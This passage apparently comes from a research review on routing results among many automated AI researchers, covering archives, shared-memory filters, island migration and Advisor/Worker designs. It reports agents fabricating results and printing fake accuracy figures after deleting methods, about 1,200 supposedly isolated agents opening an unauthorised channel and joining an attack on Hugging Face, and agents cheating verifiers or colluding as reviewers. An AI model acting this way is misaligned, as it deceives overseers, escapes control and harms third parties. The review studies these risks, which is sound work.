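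Changing the random seed, which alters the random choices a model makes as it writes, produced only superficial differences in Ganesh and colleagues' teams. The eight runs in *Fork-and-Flush* differed much more, perhaps because they worked separately for a long time. Discussion may have removed most of the random variation among Ganesh's reviewers, so new seeds probably add more variety to independent runs than to teams that talk constantly.

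Assigning agents different tasks is a more direct way to change what they do. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), groups of agents that each received a research direction covered nearly the full range of tasks and methods in human research, although within each direction their ideas still differed from those of human researchers. But starting points may not have a lasting effect if agents can abandon them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, and the team did no better than usual.

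Random assignment can work well when a program can list the options. It helped He and colleagues' agents, which had previously all started at the centre of the grid. For a project like Athanor's, a program could give each agent a random quarter of the 447 datasets and a minimum number of experiments to run before it may switch. Nobody has tested this, and some agents would spend time on poor data.

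Giving agents different background reading might also help, and Anthropic expects agents with different contexts to behave less alike than those in its experiments. Removing the reading is probably a mistake, since one of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's teams scored 29.4% with its literature survey and 20.7% without it. A developer could instead give each agent a different part of the survey, though this is also untested.

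Another approach is to reject unoriginal proposals before they use any computing time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents test a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. This raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 on flattery and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. The teams' main scores were at least as good as before. In a broader audit of the trained models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on flattery.

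A developer can also measure the problem before paying for more copies. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted their model to teams of two, three and five agents and predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 12% or less. They tested this on exam-style questions, but agreement about answers may be a poor guide to agreement about research topics. The equivalent test for research would be to ask five isolated copies what they would work on first.

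## Ways to route results among very many automated researchers

A developer who runs many automated researchers has to decide which agents see each result, when, in what form, and what they may do with it. A team of five can share everything in one forum, but with a million agents, none could read it all.

### What a million agents can read

A complete network of a million agents would have about 500 billion links. On a ring, news takes 500,000 steps to reach the farthest agent. If each agent instead has ten links to randomly chosen agents, each step reaches up to ten times as many agents as the step before, and news gets to nearly everyone in about six steps. That network has five million links, a density of 0.00001.

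These counts assume that agents pass on what they hear, which Zollman's doctors don't do. If every agent forwards everything, every agent still receives all the results, only a few steps later than on a complete network. Suppose each agent writes one 200-token report an hour and can read 20,000 tokens an hour. It can then read only 100 of the million reports written each hour. Rearranging the links doesn't change that limit, so a person or a program has to choose which 100 each agent reads.

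If all the agents read the same 100 reports, they will tend to follow the same leads. A random 100 would almost never include a report on the agent's own question. But if the developer divides the agents evenly among 100,000 questions, each agent can read the reports of all nine colleagues on its question and 91 from elsewhere, though choosing those 91 is harder.

### Open archives and shared records

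One solution is a public archive that agents search for themselves. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built one, *AgentRxiv*, for AI "laboratories", groups of agents that read the literature, run experiments and write papers. The laboratories looked for better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, which solved 70.2% of 500 maths problems without help. One laboratory wrote 40 papers, reading five of its own earlier papers before each new one, and reached 78.2%. Without access to its earlier papers, it levelled off at about 73.4% to 73.8%.

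Three laboratories that shared an archive reached 79.8%, but they wrote 120 papers and cost $280 instead of $92. They beat the best single laboratory by 1.6 percentage points, or eight of the 500 problems. Most of the benefit therefore came from memory of earlier work, which a laboratory can have without sharing anything. The three laboratories did save time, passing 76% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory. If that means seven papers each, though, they had written 21 in total, almost as many as the single laboratory.

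An archive also spreads false reports. Some of the papers contained invented results, and the software that repaired errors sometimes deleted the core of a method and printed realistic accuracy figures instead. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output behind their published scores by hand, but nobody could do that for a million reports an hour.

Zhang and colleagues' Agora system stores smaller pieces of work. Agents post single results, failures, untested ideas, attempts to reproduce another agent's result and notices of work in progress, and each entry names the entries it builds on. The 13 agents in the run described earlier published 1,703 entries while looking for a way to set up a language model without training it. The first 18 scored entries accounted for about 98% of the total improvement. After five days, more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar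 ideas.

The operators then added a ranking that favours neglected work. With its default settings, and leaving out one further adjustment, each entry's priority is:

priority = 100 × rank + 15 × √(ln(N + 1) / (d + 1)) + 50 / √(1 + s)

Here rank runs from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, N is the number of follow-up entries in the project, d is how many entries by other agents build on this one, and s is how many others have nearly the same description. If N is 1,000, a leading entry with 99 follow-ups and 24 near-copies gets 100 + 4 + 10 = 114. An entry with a rank of 0.7 and no follow-ups or near-copies gets 70 + 39 + 50 = 159. Every agent can still see every result, but the ranking directs their attention to different ones.

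The operators also told eight of the agents to avoid the largest group of ideas if it made up more than 30% of activity. Within hours, one of these agents tried a neglected part of the model and set a new record, though the gain was small (from 1.905 to 1.903, where lower is better). The ranking and the instructions were introduced on the same day, so it is unclear which helped, and there was no comparison group without Agora.

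When everyone reads the same lists, one bad entry can mislead them all. An agent once posted an untested idea with a placeholder score of −1. Lower scores were better, so Agora listed the idea first until the operators deleted the score.

### Filtering what enters the shared memory

A program can also decide which results are worth storing. In *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), three teams of agents worked in parallel on questions that required web search and other tools. After each step, a small language model decided whether to add the step to a memory shared by all three teams. The teams saw a 15 to 20 word summary of each entry and opened the full text only if they wanted it. During training, the small model was rewarded when the final answer was right, with a bonus for entries that a team had used and a penalty for storing too much.

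The following results, on two sets of tasks called AssistantBench and GAIA, are for teams running on GPT-5.1.

| What entered the memory | AssistantBench accuracy | Seconds per task | GAIA accuracy | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.0% | 1,389 | 47.9% | 1,005 |
| Every step | 23.0% | 784 | 44.2% | 967 |
| Steps chosen by an untrained model | 25.7% | 856 | 45.8% | 853 |
| Steps chosen by the trained model | 26.7% | 882 | 49.1% | 792 |

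Sharing saved time under every rule, but sharing every step lowered accuracy. The accuracy differences were small. Of GAIA's 165 tasks, agents solved two more with the trained filter than with no sharing, and six fewer when they shared everything. The trained filter let in 85% of steps, compared with 44% for the untrained one, so a filter doesn't have to be strict to help.

With a million agents, results would have to be filtered. Short summaries let an agent scan about 800 reports an hour instead of 100, but that is still fewer than one in a thousand of all reports. A filter that learns from what agents use might reject results on an unpopular theory because few agents look for them.

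### Groups that exchange results at intervals

A developer can instead divide the agents into groups that mostly work apart. The best-known example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves short programs for mathematical problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it moves programs between groups, or "islands":

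1. Every island starts with a copy of the same simple program.
2. FunSearch picks an island at random, shows the language model two of its programs, and stores the new program on the same island if it runs correctly.
3. Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the worse half of the islands, judged by each island's best score.
4. For each emptied island, it picks a surviving island at random and copies over its best program.

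If the descendants of one program always stay in the better half, the number of islands that hold them roughly doubles at each reset, so they take over ten islands in about 16 hours and 100,000 islands in about three days. Good results spread quickly even through a very large group, but each island has four undisturbed hours between resets to find something different.

Other systems use gentler rules. AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, also has islands, but its published description gives few details, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes. OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, normally keeps a new program on its parent's island. It also sorts each island's programs by features such as complexity and keeps the best of each type. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), both systems periodically copy top-scoring programs from one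 island to another. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lets a program leave its home island only once and never lets an island's best program leave, so neighbouring islands receive good programs but can't all adopt the same best one.

FunSearch can delete an idea that needs more than four hours to catch up. It also needs a fast and accurate verifier. If scores are noisy, the top scorer among 20 equally good programs will typically look almost two standard deviations better than it is, so FunSearch would keep the luckiest islands.

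The records these systems have set are only weak evidence for migration, because each system combines many features. Assumpção and colleagues removed parts of their system and concluded that its results depended on how the parts worked together. Exchange between islands also doesn't replace independent runs. FunSearch found its record solution to one problem in only four of 140 separate experiments, so a developer would need about 24 experiments for an even chance of finding it at least once.

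### Holding results back

Holding results back until a large first round of tests is complete can provide some of the benefits of a sparse network, and every result still becomes public eventually.

The necessary delay depends on how quickly the group can run tests. Telling a success rate of 0.51 from one of 0.5 takes about 10,000 trials. A thousand agents that each run ten software tests an hour finish these in one hour, while a laboratory that can run 20 tests a day needs 500 days. Software researchers can therefore take this precaution with only a short delay, but it is often impossible in biology.

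The closest evidence comes from studies of people. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people, AI agents or both. It cites work by Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) in which networks that grew denser over time could beat any fixed network, because members first explored alone and then pooled their findings. The experiments on intermittent contact among people support the same conclusion.

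Agents should send warnings immediately instead of waiting for the end of the round. If an agent discovers that a test is faulty, any delay in reporting it gives others time to waste work on the test or learn to exploit it.

### Data and failures before conclusions

Assaad's simulations suggest that agents should usually share test results instead of opinions. A useful report therefore gives the data and the exact method first and the author's interpretation last.

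Software can also label failures automatically. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long programming projects whose agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones. The software around them keeps all the results and selects what each agent sees. It separates programs that ran correctly but scored no better from programs that crashed or gave wrong answers.

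Old records can become useful again. The same researchers studied logs from CORAL, a rival system in which four agents chose their own work and shared notes while building a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. One agent added a text-formatting feature that slightly raised the score, but a version without the feature later took the lead. Sixty attempts after the discovery, a second agent read the old note, saw that the leading version lacked the feature and wrote it again, which raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01.

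The second agent had to rewrite the feature because it could not open the first agent's code, so an archive should store the work along with its description. The agent also needed some luck to find the note. Four agents had produced over 300 files of notes by the end of the run, and no program checked which proven improvements were missing from the leading version.

### Announcing plans and assigning work

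Two other CORAL agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Both started from the same program, added the same feature, submitted it two minutes apart and got the same score. Both then noticed the overlap. One posted a note claiming the next feature, but the other had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, so it added that feature too, and the scores tied again.

Neither agent in the first overlap had a result to publish when the other began, so publishing results couldn't have prevented it. The second happened even though plans were published, because reading them was optional. A more reliable method is to have software check each plan against a list of current work before the agent can start, much as the numbered slots in Park and colleagues' protocol do. With a million agents, each would need one automatic search instead of having to read the others' plans.

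A claim on such a list should expire if the agent makes no progress, because a stalled agent could otherwise keep others away from a good idea. Where results are noisy, the list should let several agents claim the same test, because the group needs the repetition.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues go further and have an agent, the Advisor, read a summary of all the results and give each "Worker" an experiment. Each Worker sees only its own task, its current program and the feedback on its last attempt. To test this design, the researchers saved the state of a project and continued from that point with one feature of the design removed at a time. The table gives averages of three runs for two tasks: making a program run in fewer processor cycles (lower is better) and rewriting libexpat (higher is better).

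| Version | Cycles, early start | Cycles, later start | libexpat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,218 | 1,197 | 16.1 |
| Full system | 1,192 | 1,170 | 18.8 |
| Advisor reads the raw record instead of a summary | 1,198 | 1,189 | 16.9 |
| Workers can read everyone's work | 1,203 | 1,175 | 16.8 |
| Workers receive no assignments | 1,195 | 1,182 | 16.5 |

Every change made the result worse on average, although some of the differences in cycles are within the variation between runs. In one of the libexpat runs without assignments, the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but the Workers never received them. All three Workers added the same feature, and none improved the score. The same overlap occurred in the other two runs.

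In a much longer run where Workers could see everyone's work, the final program took 1,336 cycles, compared with an average of 1,112 for the full system. This was only one run. It is unclear whether the Workers did worse because they copied one another or because long records distracted them, but either would be a reason to show each Worker less.

The Advisor used at most about half a percent of all tokens, so assigning work takes few tokens at this size, but the experiments involved at most 15 Workers. With one Advisor for every 15 agents below it, a million agents would need five or six levels of Advisors. If each of five levels passes on an important finding nine times out of ten, the finding reaches the top only 59% of the time. A bad judgement near the top would also misdirect thousands of agents.

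### Rules for using a result

Agents can see a better solution without having to adopt it. In *CodeEvolve*, the language model receives several other programs as "inspiration" but makes limited edits to one parent program, so it can borrow ideas while keeping most of the parent. Zhang, Ji and colleagues let each Worker keep improving its own program even when that program trails the group's best. If the Advisor moves a Worker to a new approach, the software accepts the first working program from that approach as the Worker's new baseline, even if it scores lower than the Worker's previous program.

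Rules like these protect ideas that start badly, as the new model in the Athanor project did before an agent dropped it. They also lead some agents to spend computing time on approaches that never catch up. A developer can limit this time by giving each approach a fixed number of tests before comparing it with the leading one, or by assigning only a small share of the agents to explore.

### Independent assessment and competing approaches

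Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes rules for a scientific community of AI agents. To keep the community's judgements independent, he would spread research across competing approaches and choose reviewers that belong to different operators and, where possible, run on different families of models. Each reviewer would record its assessment before seeing the others'.

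The order matters because of information cascades. If five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If the last four copy the first, the group is right only 70% of the time. Recording reviews separately can't correct a mistake that all five share, so Törnberg also wants to record which model produced each contribution.

He would also separate two decisions that journals usually combine. Reviewers would first decide whether the evidence supports a claim, and every sound result would enter the record, including negative results and repeated experiments. A separate judgement of importance would determine how prominently the record displayed each result. To get the reviewing done, operators would earn credits by assessing others' work and spend them to submit their own. Publication would be provisional, and each correction would link to the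 later work that relied on the mistake.

Törnberg acknowledges that agents could collude, or write careless reviews to collect credits, and that rules designed for people may not suit AI agents. He suggests testing the rules on groups of agents that differ only in the rules they follow. He has built a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that implements several of the proposals, but he reports no results from it.

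### What isolation costs

The most certain drawback of isolation is duplicated work. In the *Learning to Share* experiment on AssistantBench, three teams without a shared memory took more than 1.5 times as long as teams with the trained filter, and their answers were no better. Isolation is worth the duplicated work only if it leads the groups to try different things, which copies of one model may not do.

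Corrections also travel slowly through a sparse network. On a ring, a correction follows the original error one link at a time, while agents it hasn't reached keep building on the error. Agora's records could help avoid this delay because they link each entry to the earlier ones it depends on. The best result in its main run rested on 144 earlier entries, and other agents had reproduced only 40 of them. If one of the remaining 104 turned out to be wrong, software could use the links to find everything that depended on it and send the correction straight to the affected agents, whatever network they normally used. Somebody should repeat the failed test first, because a false correction would spread just as fast.

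The objection about oversight is more serious. People can search one shared record more easily than thousands of separate ones, and agents may not stay isolated even if their developer intends them to. Törnberg writes that in the July 2026 incident on OpenAI's security benchmark, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on the company Hugging Face.

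A developer who wants separate groups therefore has to enforce the separation in software and record every permitted exchange. Zhang, Ji and colleagues use the operating system to block Workers from one another's files, and keep all lasting information where people can inspect it or restore an earlier version. This setup can hide results from other agents without hiding them from the people in charge. However, a program that cheats on its test can still remain undetected in the stored results.

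### Matching the rule to the conditions

Hemmatian and colleagues warn against prescribing one network for every task, because a network that helps with one task can hurt performance on another. In the table below, "model" means a simulation, proof or calculation, and "experiment" means a test on AI agents unless the entry mentions people. None of the experiments involved close to a million agents doing research.

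| Condition | Routing rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable verifier, many steps that agents can check | Share each confirmed step at once and assign different searches | Experiment: Park and colleagues, on a few tasks |
| Verifier that can check only finished answers | Use independent runs, keep every answer and check them all | Mostly model; Park and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs are weak support |
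| Verifier that agents can cheat | Use hidden tests before accepting work and send warnings at once | Experiment: Vaid |
| No verifier | Share data before opinions and record assessments separately | Model alone: Assaad; Törnberg's proposal is untested |
| Noisy results, few researchers, greedy agents | Use sparse links, or hold results until a large first round is complete | Model alone |
| Failures that reliably rule something out | Send them automatically to agents working on the same components | Model and experiment: Zheng and colleagues |
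| Agents that already explore enough | Share all results at once | Model alone |
| Agents that copy the leader | Use separate groups that exchange results at intervals | Models and experiments with people |
| Copies of one model with a shared bias | Assign different starting points; cutting links does little | Experiment for starting points: He and colleagues; mostly model for links |
| Small budget for each agent | Keep communication to a minimum | Experiment: Park and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
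| Large budget, many agents | Keep a central record, show short summaries and assign tasks | Experiment with at most 15 Workers: Zhang, Ji and colleagues |
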